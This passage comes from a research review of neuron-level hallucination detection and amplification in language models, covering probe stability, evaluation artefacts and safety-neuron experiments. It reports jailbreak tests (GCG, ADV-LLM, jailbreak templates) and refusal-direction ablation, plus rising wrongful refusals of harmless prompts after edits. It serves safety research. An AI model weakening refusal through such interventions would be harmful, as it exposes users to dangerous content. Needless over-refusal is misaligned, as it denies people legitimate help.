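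| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a close substitute | Overlap between bootstrap samples | Also at the top under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute that the classifier had not selected. No comparable rate is reported for randomly chosen neurons, so this doesn't show that hallucination neurons are unusually redundant. It does show that most of them aren't the only neurons carrying their information, which undermines a claim of unique localisation.

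The bootstrap lists overlap more than their Jaccard similarities may suggest. For two sets of equal size, a similarity of 0.45 means that they share about 62% of their neurons, and 0.69 means about 82%. Random selections from the model's 348,160 neurons would share almost none. The procedure therefore selects some of the same neurons repeatedly, but a large part of each list depends on which training cases were in the sample. Vaddi and Vaddi got a similar result in 60 experiments on five other models, where refitting each classifier with different random seeds gave an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467. They interpret this as a sign of a genuine signal, which seems right, but it is a poor basis for naming individual neurons.

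Cavus and colleagues keep every neuron with a non-zero coefficient, so their 22 neurons may include both positive and negative coefficients, and their results don't separate the two. The fitted classifiers they released should contain the signs. Until someone reports the signs, the diagnostics apply to L1 selection in general and can't show whether negative-coefficient neurons are more or less stable than H-Neurons.

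The number of neurons selected also depends on the penalty strength, λ. In *Week 2* (2026), another report from his unreviewed project, Nguyen describes raising C, which is 1/λ, to allow more neurons. The number with positive coefficients rose from 38 at C = 1 to 219 at C = 3, and accuracy rose by 4 percentage points to 80.5%. A claim that a few dozen neurons predict hallucination therefore depends partly on the chosen penalty. Gao and colleagues choose the penalty using a rule that includes preserving the model's performance, and there is no reason to expect that rule to recover any true number of hallucination neurons.

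A large coefficient can be misleading. Nguyen's top-ranked neuron, number 4288 in layer 20, had a coefficient of 12.17, 1.65 times the next largest, but its AUROC when used alone was only 0.590, while another neuron reached 0.703. It made the largest contribution to the classifier's score in just 7.4% of cases, and leaving it out reduced accuracy by one percentage point. The classifier didn't select it at C = 0.3 or below, and at C = 10 it ranked eleventh.

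Nguyen concludes that the neuron is an artefact of the L1 penalty and stands in for a group of correlated neurons. There is good evidence that the classifier can work without the neuron, but the evidence for the correlated group is weaker, since the highest correlation he reports for the neuron is 0.492, well below the 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues use. The information may be spread over many neurons that each resemble this one only slightly.

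Vankadaru and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this kind of spread. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each separated correct from hallucinated medical answers, so a neuron that was less active on hallucinations could rank as highly as one that was more active. They compared classifiers using the top-ranked neurons with classifiers using random neurons from the same layer. Using the top-ranked neurons helped mostly when the classifiers had fewer than about 50 neurons. With about 300 neurons, random ones did just as well. The table gives AUROC for each model's best layer.

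| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

A classifier trained on the whole layer does worse than one trained on 500 random neurons, probably because with thousands of inputs and limited data it starts to fit noise. These results are compatible with H-Neurons beating random neurons in the original paper. When a classifier uses only a few dozen neurons, careful selection helps because a random set may miss most of the signal. The chosen neurons are therefore an efficient sample, but the rest of the layer can still contain the same information. Gao and colleagues note that L2 regularization, which leaves weight on many neurons, usually predicts 1–3% better than L1.

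### Response length

A classifier trained to detect invented answers may partly detect other features that tend to accompany them, and in *Week 2* Nguyen reports that response length is often one. When he averaged CETT over whole responses, the 38 selected neurons followed length 3.7 to 16 times more strongly than truth, and length was the stronger influence on 36 of them.

This could easily happen even if no neuron tracks response length. Long responses contain more explanation and hedging than short ones, so neuron activity averaged over their tokens reflects a different mix of text. If a model also writes more when it makes something up, neurons that respond to explanation will look like hallucination neurons. If it writes more when it knows the answer, the same neurons could get negative coefficients.

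Nguyen's result shows that the neurons respond to length, but not how much of the H-Neurons classifier's accuracy comes from it. His comparison covers the full response, while Gao and colleagues test their classifier on the answer tokens alone, which removes most of the surrounding text. Length is probably a bigger problem for anyone who uses the option in the released code that skips marking the answer tokens and averages over all of the output.

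The medical results suggest that response length doesn't fully explain the classifiers' performance. Vankadaru and colleagues measured activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the length of the response couldn't directly affect the measurement. Their classifiers still had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. However, the model may already have been preparing a long answer, and the classifiers may also have been detecting which questions are difficult. A better test would compare true and invented answers of the same length, or give the classifier length as an additional input and see which neurons keep their coefficients.

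### Prediction without unique neurons

The clearest sign that prediction and localisation are separate comes from moving classifiers between datasets. Cavus and colleagues selected neurons for NQ-Open and BioASQ independently, and the two sets had no neuron in common. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, which is better than its 0.702 on NQ-Open itself. Different neurons evidently carry enough of the same information. (Its balanced accuracy on BioASQ was only 54%, so it ranked the answers well but put the dividing line in the wrong place.)

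All six transfers between their three datasets did better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four selected neurons, and one of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's selection for BioASQ. This neuron is a reasonable candidate for closer study, but MedGemma is a version of the same model, so the neuron's reappearance there isn't independent confirmation.

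Vaddi and Vaddi are much more pessimistic about transfer. They trained classifiers in six domains, including law, finance and computer code, and found an average AUROC of 0.783 when testing in the same domain but only 0.563 in a different one. Some results were far below chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, so it tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

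They attribute this to separate hallucination mechanisms for different kinds of knowledge, but the choice of tasks could also explain it. Several tasks ask for a label, such as whether code is vulnerable or whether an action is wrong, and a mistake on such a task isn't much like inventing a fact. If a model says "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on another, activity associated with "yes" predicts mistakes on the first and correct answers on the second. This would produce below-chance transfer without any hallucination mechanism. Some of the test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 cases.

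The evidence therefore still supports the claim that neuron activity predicts invented answers, at least for factual questions similar to those in the training data. It also supports the claim that fewer than 0.1% of neurons are enough to make a useful prediction. It doesn't support the stronger claim that hallucination is located only in those neurons.

The evidence is weaker still for neurons with negative coefficients. Cavus and colleagues tested whether the procedure selects a neuron again after the data change, but not whether its coefficient keeps the same sign. A neuron that corrects for another could plausibly lose its negative coefficient, or get a positive one, if the classifier selects a different neuron to pair with it. Refitting the classifier on many bootstrap samples and recording the signs would be enough to check this, and is worth doing before anyone amplifies these neurons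 and attributes the result to what they suppress.

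## Amplifying hallucination-associated neurons

Almost all the evidence on amplifying classifier-selected neurons comes from H-Neurons, which have positive coefficients. Amplifying them seems to make models more likely to go along with misleading context and false premises, but has very little effect on their accuracy on factual questions. For harmful requests, the result depends on the maximum answer length and on how the judge separates borderline answers from harmful ones.

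### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues suspected that models invent answers for much the same reason they give in to users, which is that satisfying the request takes priority over accuracy or safety. They call this over-compliance. If H-Neurons drive it, amplifying them should change behaviour even on tasks that don't involve recalling facts.

They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Mistral (7B and 24B), Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B). They scaled every H-Neuron in each model by factors from 0 to 3 and measured the compliance rate. The false-premise questions come from FalseQA, and those with fabricated context come from FaithEval. In the sycophancy test, the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The 390 harmful requests cover 13 categories. GPT-4o judges the responses to false premises and harmful requests, while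 a rule-based parser does most of the scoring on the other two tests.

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 (neurons switched off) to 3 (tripled) adds about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. But going from 0 to 1 only restores the neurons to their normal strength. If the increase is linear, amplifying them from 1 to 3 would add about 6 points in the smaller models and 5 in the larger ones.

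Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust to this kind of interference. That may be right, but the researchers also scaled a larger share of the neurons in the smaller models, more than twice as large on average, which could account for some of the difference in slope. The classifier selected 0.35 neurons per thousand in Mistral 7B, for example, and only 0.01 per thousand in Llama 70B.

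Compliance didn't always rise steadily. On FalseQA and the harmful requests, it fluctuated or temporarily dropped in some models at intermediate amplification factors. On the sycophancy test, Gemma 3 4B became more compliant at first and then less so as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues think that strong amplification may push the model's internal state outside its normal range.

The way sycophancy is measured might also contribute. The measure counts only questions that the model first answers correctly, so if amplification makes some of those first answers wrong, the rates at different amplification factors cover different sets of questions.

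The most important omission is a comparison with random neurons. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for their classifier, but the December 2025 paper reports no results from scaling them. It does show mathematically that multiplying a neuron's activation by 3 roughly triples its CETT, because one neuron adds so little to its layer's output that CETT's denominator barely changes. This confirms that the factor controls the size of the neuron's contribution. But this holds for any neuron, and CETT has no sign, so the derivation doesn't show that H-Neurons push towards compliance.

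Gao and colleagues caution that simply turning neurons up or down isn't enough for effective control, because reducing hallucination has to be balanced against keeping the model helpful.

### Factual accuracy

If H-Neurons cause hallucination, switching them off should make a model invent fewer answers, and amplifying them should make it invent more. Cavus and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out factual questions per condition, with five random seeds. They also scaled an equal number of random neurons in each of the same layers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

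| Model and questions | Selected neurons off | Unchanged | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Accuracy fell in both models when Cavus and colleagues switched the neurons off and when they amplified them. They conclude that these neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones, but they base this on a statistically significant difference between "off" and "unchanged", a test that doesn't include the random neurons. In Gemma, the gap in accuracy between the selected neurons and the random ones is only one percentage point. The random baseline is a single number, reported without a scaling factor. If it means the random neurons were off, then switching off arbitrary neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost.

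The MedGemma result is even harder to interpret, because scaling random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the change from turning the selected neurons off. Differences of about a point are evidently easy to produce.

The loss of accuracy could still fit the original hypothesis if Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers here, as they did when selecting neurons. A model that said "I don't know" more often after the intervention would then lose accuracy even if it invented fewer answers. Counting refusals separately would show whether this happened. Cavus and colleagues didn't test the model on false premises, sycophancy or harmful requests, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out general damage to it.

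Vaddi and Vaddi found that neither switching off nor amplifying hallucination-associated neurons had a statistically significant effect on the hallucination rate. They scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in Qwen2.5 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 held-out questions in each of six domains. Switching the neurons off changed the rate by 0.19 percentage points in the domain used to select them. Scaling them by 3 changed it by −0.06 points in that domain and −0.42 points in the others. Scaling random neurons also had practically no effect.

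They conclude that the neurons are good markers of hallucination but too few to control it. They also note that Gao and colleagues measured over-compliance, not factual accuracy, so the results don't contradict each other. I find this plausible. When a model doesn't know an answer, scaling the neurons won't supply it, but could still change whether the model guesses. Most of the six domains are poorly suited to detecting such a change, because their tasks ask for a label or a multiple-choice answer, and a guess is the only normal response.

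### Misleading context and false premises

Nguyen's replication on Gemma 3 4B includes a comparison with random neurons, which the original lacks. He scaled the 38 neurons with positive coefficients on 1,000 FaithEval questions, then did the same with eight random sets of 38. The table, from the results in *Week 2*, shows how often the model followed the fabricated context.

| Factor | H-Neurons | Random neurons |
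|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | about 66.0% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 70.5% | about 66.1% |

Increasing the H-Neurons' scaling factor from 0 (off) to 3 (tripled) raised compliance by 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 8.5. Amplification alone, from 1 to 3, raised it by 4.5 points (2.9 to 6.1), according to the *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*. The slope was 2.09 points per unit of the scaling factor for the H-Neurons and 0.02 for the random sets of neurons.

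This is the best evidence that amplifying H-Neurons does something that amplifying arbitrary neurons doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because Nguyen reports matching the random sets only in number, not by layer, and nearly half of the H-Neurons are in the first third of the network. Still, a slope a hundred times larger is hard to explain by layer differences alone.

It's less clear that the effect is over-compliance. Nguyen's prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge if the context conflicted with established facts, so a model that followed the fabricated context was disobeying an instruction. He concludes that the neurons affect how much the model follows the supplied content and how it formats its answers, rather than simply controlling obedience.

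Whether following the context is bad also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues use FaithEval's accuracy score as their compliance rate, so they count an answer as a failure when the benchmark counts it as correct. But a model asked to summarise a document should usually stick to it. Nguyen's reports describe a higher score as a safety problem in some places and as an improvement in others.

#### Most answers don't change

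The average also doesn't show how few answers change with the scaling factor. In *Swing Characterization*, Nguyen tracks each of the 1,000 questions across seven factors from 0 to 3. The model followed the context at every factor on 600 questions, at none on 262, and at only some on 138.

| Change as the factor rises | Questions |
|---|---|
| From resisting the context to following it | 94 |
| From following the context to resisting it | 32 |
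| Back and forth | 12 |

Scaling up made the model give way to the context on three questions for every one on which it helped the model resist. Nguyen suggests that the neurons override knowledge in the first group and resolve uncertainty in the second. A simpler possibility is that the neurons' activations have different signs on different prompts, so amplifying them would push the model in opposite directions. Recording the signed activations on all 138 questions would show which explanation fits better.

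A classifier using question features such as topic, source and length predicted which answers would change only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.54). Many of the 138 were probably close calls already, so a small change in either direction was enough to flip them.

#### A parser that missed correct answers

On a second FaithEval prompt, a scoring problem made amplification appear to have the opposite effect, increasing the model's resistance to false context. The prompt asked for the exact answer, but the scoring program looked for a letter. As the factor rose, the model more often wrote "Energy molecules" instead of "D) Energy molecules", which the program counted as not complying. With the neurons tripled, measured compliance was only 63.6%.

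The number of answers the program couldn't read rose from 9 to 150. Nguyen matched 140 of these to one of the options by their text, which brought compliance up to 72.1%. He made this correction only for the highest factor, so it doesn't give a reliable slope, but it removes the apparent safety benefit. Other studies that use a rule-based parser should report how many answers it fails to read at each factor.

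#### False premises and general capability

On 687 FalseQA questions, scaling the hallucination-associated neurons from off to triple their normal activation increased acceptance of false premises by 4.8 points (1.3 to 8.3), though not steadily. The slope was about 1.6 points per unit of scaling, while three random sets of neurons had slopes near zero. This supports the original finding on a task where going along with the prompt is more clearly a mistake.

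Neither result shows that the rest of the model still works normally. In *Week 2*, Nguyen lists this as an open gap and says that the increase in compliance would be meaningless if scaling were just damaging the model. The random sets make it unlikely that disturbing any 38 neurons would cause such damage, but H-Neurons might be more important to the model than typical neurons.

His next report, *Week 3*, shows that a benchmark score can change for reasons unrelated to what the benchmark is meant to measure. Nguyen partly removed a refusal direction from Gemma's residual stream. At one strength, FaithEval compliance rose to 70.2%, nearly the same as with tripled H-Neurons. At the next strength, compliance fell below the normal level because the model chose option B 58% of the time, up from 27%. Every answer was still readable, so a check for garbled output would have missed the problem.

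### Harmful requests

Nguyen put 100 harmful requests into each of five jailbreak templates, for a total of 500 prompts. He initially cut off the answers at 256 tokens, as Gao and colleagues had done. Tripling the neurons' activations instead of turning them off increased the share of harmful answers by 6.2 points, with an interval of 2.4 to 10.0.

In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen describes how he came to doubt this result. While labelling answers by hand, he noticed that some marked safe seemed to stop just before the harmful part. He regenerated a few with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and some went on to give harmful content. He then raised the limit to 5,000 tokens, which none reached.

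The short limit hid a larger share of harmful answers when the neurons were off, because the model then usually wrote a longer disclaimer before it complied. Suppose the harmful content starts at token 300 with the neurons off and at token 150 with them tripled. A judge who sees only the first 256 tokens will count the first answer as safe and the second as harmful, so amplification will seem to have turned a refusal into compliance when it only shortened the disclaimer.

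With full answers, the increase was 3.0 points, and the interval of −1.2 to 7.2 included zero. Nguyen calls the original slope a truncation artefact, which is a little too strong because the new interval also includes 6.2. The full answers leave it unclear whether amplification affects the number of harmful responses.

#### From more harmful to worse

He then had GPT-4o label each full answer clearly harmful, borderline or not harmful, instead of just harmful or safe, and rate how specific and usable any harmful content was.

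| Factor | Harmful, two-way judge | Clearly harmful, graded judge | Most usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4% | 18.8% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 31.0% | 24.6% | 9.8% |
| 1.5 | 32.2% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 33.4% | 26.4% | 14.0% |

(*Week 3* also gives the last figure for factor 1 as 8.1%, without explaining the difference.)

When the hallucination-associated neurons were tripled rather than turned off, the share of clearly harmful answers rose by 7.6 points (3.6 to 11.6). Harmful material also began earlier and took up 73% of the response instead of 58%. The share of answers with no disclaimer rose from 2% to 8%.

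Much of this increase comes from restoring the neurons to normal rather than amplifying them. Clearly harmful answers rose by 5.8 points from factor 0 to factor 1, the normal level, and by 1.8 from factor 1 to factor 3. The most usable category rose by 4 to 6 points in each interval, depending on which figure for factor 1 is right. Nguyen's essay attributes the whole increase in severity to amplification, but in his data roughly half of it occurs below the normal level. A fair estimate is that amplification alone causes a small, uncertain increase in how many of this model's answers are harmful and a more noticeable increase in how bad they are.

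Nguyen changed his interpretation repeatedly in less than a month. On 19 March 2026 he reported more harmful answers. By 25 March he thought that scaling changed the style of the answers but not how many were harmful. On 30 March, using the graded judge, he reported that harmful answers became both more frequent and more severe.

The latest interpretation, from 13 April, is that the measured effect on the frequency of harmful answers depends on the evaluator. Nguyen compared two versions of his graded evaluator on the same answers. The slope for the share of harmful answers was 2.30 points per unit (0.99 to 3.58) with version 2 and 0.46 (−1.46 to 2.41) with version 3. Version 3 also separates partial from substantive compliance, and substantive compliance increased by 2.00 points per unit (0.11 to 3.87).

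He attributes most of the disagreement to borderline answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are clearly harmful and another 20 are borderline, and scaling makes 8 of the borderline answers clearly harmful. An evaluator that counts only clearly harmful answers will report an increase from 20 to 28, while one that also counts borderline answers will report 40 both times. So the same change can appear as an increase in frequency or only in severity, depending on whether the evaluator counts borderline answers as harmful.

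Nguyen prefers version 3 for its more detailed categories and doesn't claim that it is more accurate. In *Core story*, a later summary of the project, he reports that it agreed with 96% of held-out labels, the same as StrongREJECT, an existing evaluator. He keeps the April reading on the project's front page, *Detection Is Not Enough*, and classes the harmful-request results as supporting evidence instead of a main finding.

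One reason for this caution is that the random comparison is much weaker here than on FaithEval. A single random set had a slope of −0.34 under version 3, with an interval of −2.28 to 1.61. This interval overlaps the one for substantive compliance, so it isn't yet clear that H-Neurons differ from other neurons on this test. The model also samples its answers with some randomness. Under the two-way judge, 22% of prompts got a different label at factor 3 than at factor 0, and without repeated samples at the same factor, there is no way to know how many of those labels would have changed anyway.

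#### What this means for the original result

Gao and colleagues used the same 256-token limit and the same kind of two-way judgement, so their slopes for harmful requests could have the same problem. Nguyen's rerun doesn't prove that they do, because it covers only the smallest of their six models and uses different requests and templates. The other five might write shorter disclaimers, or none, in which case the limit would matter less. Regenerating their answers at full length would be a fairly easy way to find out.

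The limit shouldn't affect the results on misleading context, because those answers are usually a letter or a short phrase. The evidence that amplification makes the model follow false context is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the model help with harmful requests, which are the more serious safety concern.

### Do H-Neurons oppose refusal?

If amplified H-Neurons do make harmful answers worse, one explanation is that they are suppressive neurons that reduce refusal. Nguyen tested a version of this explanation in *Week 3*. He computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and compared it with the combined change that scaling the H-Neurons makes in each layer. He also examined a refusal subspace, a small set of directions related to refusal, and repeated the measurements with 100 random sets of neurons matched by layer.

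The H-Neurons overlapped with the refusal subspace more than the random sets did, but nearly all of the overlap was in layer 33, the last layer. About two thirds of the change in that layer lay within the subspace, compared with less than 2% in every other layer.

He then checked whether the overlap on a given prompt correlated with a change in behaviour. The four correlations were weak, at most 0.12 in magnitude. When he left out layer 33, three dropped to about zero and the other changed sign.

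A strong connection in the last layer can matter, since that layer writes directly to the scores for the next token. But the result depends on very few neurons, and an overlap with a subspace doesn't show whether they make refusal more or less likely. Scaling only the layer 33 H-Neurons, and then only the others, would show whether the effect on harmful answers comes from layer 33.

### Neurons with negative coefficients

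None of these four studies amplified the negative-coefficient neurons alone. Gao et al. and Nguyen scaled only H-Neurons. Cavus et al. may have scaled neurons of both signs, and so may Vaddi and Vaddi, who don't report the signs. A brief search of preprints found no direct test, though someone may have run one and described it only in a code repository or forum post.

We can't tell from the mixed sets what the positive and negative neurons do separately. If amplifying the positive neurons made a model invent more and amplifying the negative ones made it invent less, scaling both could produce almost no change. The null finding from Vaddi and Vaddi is compatible with this kind of cancellation, or with neither group having any effect.

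Amplifying a negative-coefficient neuron raises its CETT, which automatically lowers the classifier's predicted chance of an invented answer, whatever the model does. So a lower prediction doesn't show that the model has become more truthful.

For example, a classifier might use one H-Neuron with a coefficient of 10 and a CETT of 0.1, and another neuron with a coefficient of −10 and a CETT of 0.05. The total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a 62% predicted chance of an invented answer. Tripling the second neuron's activation raises its CETT to about 0.15. The total becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the predicted chance drops to 38%. The model could give the same wrong answer in both cases, so someone has to judge the answers instead of relying on the classifier's score to measure the experiment's success.

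Nguyen trained a second hallucination detector on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's activity into many directions that are easier to interpret. It detected invented answers as well as the H-Neurons did, with an AUROC of 0.848 compared with 0.843. But scaling those features changed FaithEval compliance by only 0.12 to 0.16 points per unit, depending on the method, whereas scaling the H-Neurons changed it by about 2.1. If features that predict hallucinations equally well can have almost no effect when amplified, a negative coefficient is a poor reason to expect that amplifying a neuron will improve safety.

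Turning H-Neurons down and amplifying the negative-coefficient neurons both lower the classifier's score, but they act on different neurons with different output weights, so one isn't a substitute for the other. Switching off the H-Neurons reduced compliance by 1.8 points in Nguyen's FaithEval experiment, but amplifying the negative-coefficient neurons might do nothing or even increase compliance.

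A first attempt would need little new work, because Gao and colleagues' released code already fits the classifier and scales the neurons with positive weights. Selecting the ones with negative weights is a small change.

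## Amplifying neurons tied to refusal, sycophancy and toxic text

Other researchers have amplified neurons that they selected for their effect on safe behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or correcting a false claim. When the neurons promote the safe behaviour, moderate amplification has usually helped, though it has often made the model worse in other ways, and stronger amplification has sometimes backfired. There is much less evidence on neurons that oppose refusal. None of the neuron experiments below amplifies a group shown to oppose it, and the closest experiment uses learned features, which aren't single neurons.

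### Doubling the neurons that correct false premises

Liu and colleagues looked for neurons that make a model object to wrong premises, as in the prompt "The capital of France is London, right?" They compared the model's activity on such prompts with its activity on matching prompts with correct premises. They then scored the neurons as they had for refusal, but along a direction from "Yes" to "No", and kept those with the largest scores.

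The ranking used the size of each neuron's score and ignored its sign, so the list could include some neurons that push towards agreement. But ablation shows that together these neurons push against accepting a false premise. Switching off ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B cut its correction rate from 51.5% to zero on 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

Doubling ten neurons had the opposite effect. The table shows how often each model corrected the premise.

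| Model and prompts | Normal | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16 prompts used to find the neurons | 56% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B, 50 new prompts | 44% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B, 200 TruthfulQA prompts | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 200 TruthfulQA prompts | 52% | 88% |

In the 4B model, the gain on TruthfulQA is half the gain on the 50 new prompts, so part of the gain probably depends on how the prompts are written. Still, neither gain is likely to be chance. Treating the normal and doubled runs as independent samples gives rough 95% intervals of 4 to 24 points on TruthfulQA and 9 to 47 points on the new prompts. The range of useful multipliers is narrow, since multiplying the activations by five made the text less coherent.

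The doubling results include no comparison with random neurons. Liu and colleagues did make that comparison when they ablated refusal neurons, and found that ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. This makes it less likely that disturbing any ten neurons would improve correction, but the comparison involved a different intervention and a different behaviour.

A bigger omission is that the table includes no correct premises, so a model that simply said "No" more often would also score higher. Suppose doubling the neurons' activity raised corrections from 49 to 63 on 100 wrong premises, but also raised objections from 2 to 16 on 100 correct ones. The model would have gained 14 right answers and lost 14. Doubling probably does better than this, because Liu and colleagues selected neurons that react differently to wrong and correct premises. Still, over-correction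 is a failure much like over-refusal and needs to be measured separately.

#### The same neurons can make a model give in

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user objects to it. Qwen3.5-2B gave in on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%), but on none with 20 of the selected neurons switched off. For example, it had apologised for correctly saying that humans have 46 chromosomes and changed its answer to 48, but with the neurons switched off it kept its answer of 46.

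So switching off these neurons makes the model better at resisting an objection and worse at correcting a false premise. According to Liu and colleagues, the neurons make the model second-guess a claim it has just encountered, which helps if the claim is the user's mistake but hurts if it is the model's own correct answer.

If that's right, doubling the neurons' output should make the model give in more often when a user objects. Liu and colleagues report only ablation results for this test, so the main risk of amplification has not been measured. Whether these neurons oppose safe or unsafe behaviour depends on which of the two situations the model is in.

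The effects of individual neurons don't simply add up either. In a test with 16 false premises, switching off one neuron changed one answer and switching off another changed two, but switching off both changed five. This would be expected if many answers switch between "Yes" and "No" only under the combined effect of several neurons. An experiment that amplifies one neuron at a time could therefore show almost no effect, even if amplifying the group has a large one.

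#### Changing the opening of an answer

With ten neurons switched off, the 2B model began its answer by agreeing that London was the capital of France, then stated that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. The ablation changed how the answer began without removing the knowledge. Amplification may also act mainly on the opening, so a judge needs to read the full answer to tell whether the model has become more accurate or only starts with "No".

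Liu and colleagues found something similar with 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B. Switching them off changed the form of the response on 80% of 520 harmful requests, but they classed only three responses as harmful compliance, all with disclaimers. Usually the model warned that the request was illegal and unethical instead of saying it was unable to assist. In a smaller test, 12 of 14 refusals turned into compliance. They don't reconcile the two results, but in the smaller test they examined only the first 60 tokens and may have counted warnings as compliance.

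Of these 50 neurons, 28 are the closest in the study to negative-weight neurons, because their output weights have a negative component along the direction from compliant openers to refusal openers. Liu and colleagues describe these 28 as suppressing compliance, but that is true only when their activations are also negative. The ablation shows that the 50 neurons together favour refusal, but not what each of the 28 does. Measuring their signed activations on harmful prompts would show that, and amplifying only these 28 would directly test the question that the classifier studies left open.

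The direction of the effect can also depend on the topic. Switching off the 50 neurons made the model refuse 7 of 17 suicide-related prompts more clearly. Some neurons that support refusal in general may soften its wording on this subject, so amplifying all of them could weaken those refusals.

### Scaling up neurons that write towards refusal

Chu and colleagues ran the broadest test of amplification. They took the 1% of neurons that write most strongly towards refusal, which they call "safety neurons", and multiplied their output weights by 1.5. This has the same direct effect as multiplying the neurons' activations by 1.5.

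Five of the six models already gave safe responses to nearly all plain harmful requests, so the informative results come from jailbreaks. Of the two jailbreak attacks, GCG adds a string of text found by automated search, and ADV-LLM uses a language model trained to produce jailbreaks. The table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged safe.

| Model | GCG, normal | GCG, amplified | ADV-LLM, normal | ADV-LLM, amplified |
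|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 96% | 14% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 66% | 9% | 12% |
| Guanaco 7B | 6% | 22% | 10% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 88% | 3% | 41% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53% | 91% | 8% | 42% |

Safety rose in every model under both attacks, by an average of 30 points for GCG and 25 for ADV-LLM. This is good evidence that amplifying neurons that push towards refusal makes refusal more robust. The main gap is again the lack of a comparison with random neurons. Chu and colleagues made this comparison for ablation, but their table of amplification results doesn't include random neurons.

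The attacks had also been prepared for the unmodified models. Chu and colleagues later searched for new GCG strings against models in which they had amplified selected attention heads and, in some cases, the neurons too. The average safety rate against these new strings was about 71%, compared with about 86% for the best edits against the old ones. Both rates are well above those of the unmodified models, but part of the measured protection evidently comes from changing the model after the attack was prepared.

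#### When more amplification reduces safety

A larger factor should produce a larger push towards refusal, but the resulting behaviour can change course. Chu and colleagues doubled the output of selected attention heads and then varied the factor for the top 1% of neurons. These are the safety rates under GCG:

| Model | Factor 1.5 | Factor 2 | Factor 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 72% | 9% |
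| Mistral 7B | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 99% | 86% |

In Llama 3, the highest amplification factor leaves the model far less safe than before any editing. The head settings are the same in every column, so the decline comes from amplifying the neurons, though it might not occur if the heads were unedited. Mistral shows no such decline over the same range of factors.

Amplifying the neurons by even a factor of 1.5 can be too much when combined with other changes. Doubling the attention heads alone raised Llama 3's safety rate under ADV-LLM to 89%. Amplifying the neurons as well lowered it to 27%, and safe responses to plain harmful requests fell from 100% to 91%. Later layers may respond differently when the residual stream is outside its usual range, but the safety rates don't show what went wrong. Samples of the unsafe answers would help distinguish fluent harmful advice from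 broken text that the classifier flagged.

#### The cost to other behaviour

Chu and colleagues measured most side effects with the edits combined, so it is unclear how much the neurons contributed. On 1,000 harmless prompts that look suspicious, the average refusal rate rose from 34% to 41%. The rate fell from 69% to 64% in Llama 2, which was already very cautious, but rose from 32% to 48% in Mistral. Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal, which is hard to accept for Mistral, where the edits added a wrongful refusal on about one prompt in six.

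On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, amplifying the neurons by a factor of 1.5 on top of the head edits changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +0.8 points, averaging −0.8, which gives a rough estimate of the neurons' own effect. Raising the factor to 2 lowered Llama 3's accuracy by another 7.6 points but made little difference in most of the other models. Perplexity rose modestly in some models, but in Llama 2 the combined edit raised it from 11.6 to 18.4.

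A similar trade-off appears outside safety. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, amplified neurons associated with each of 18 languages. This moved the output towards nearly all of the target languages and sometimes improved performance on tasks in the same language, but generally worsened performance in other languages. If neurons tied to refusal behave similarly, a benchmark that measures only refusal of harmful requests will miss most of the decline in performance on other tasks.

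### Switching off what favours compliance

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) remove opposition to refusal by setting rows of a model's weight matrices to zero. They don't amplify anything, but their edits test a prediction from the first section, that ablating neurons which oppose safe behaviour should make a model safer.

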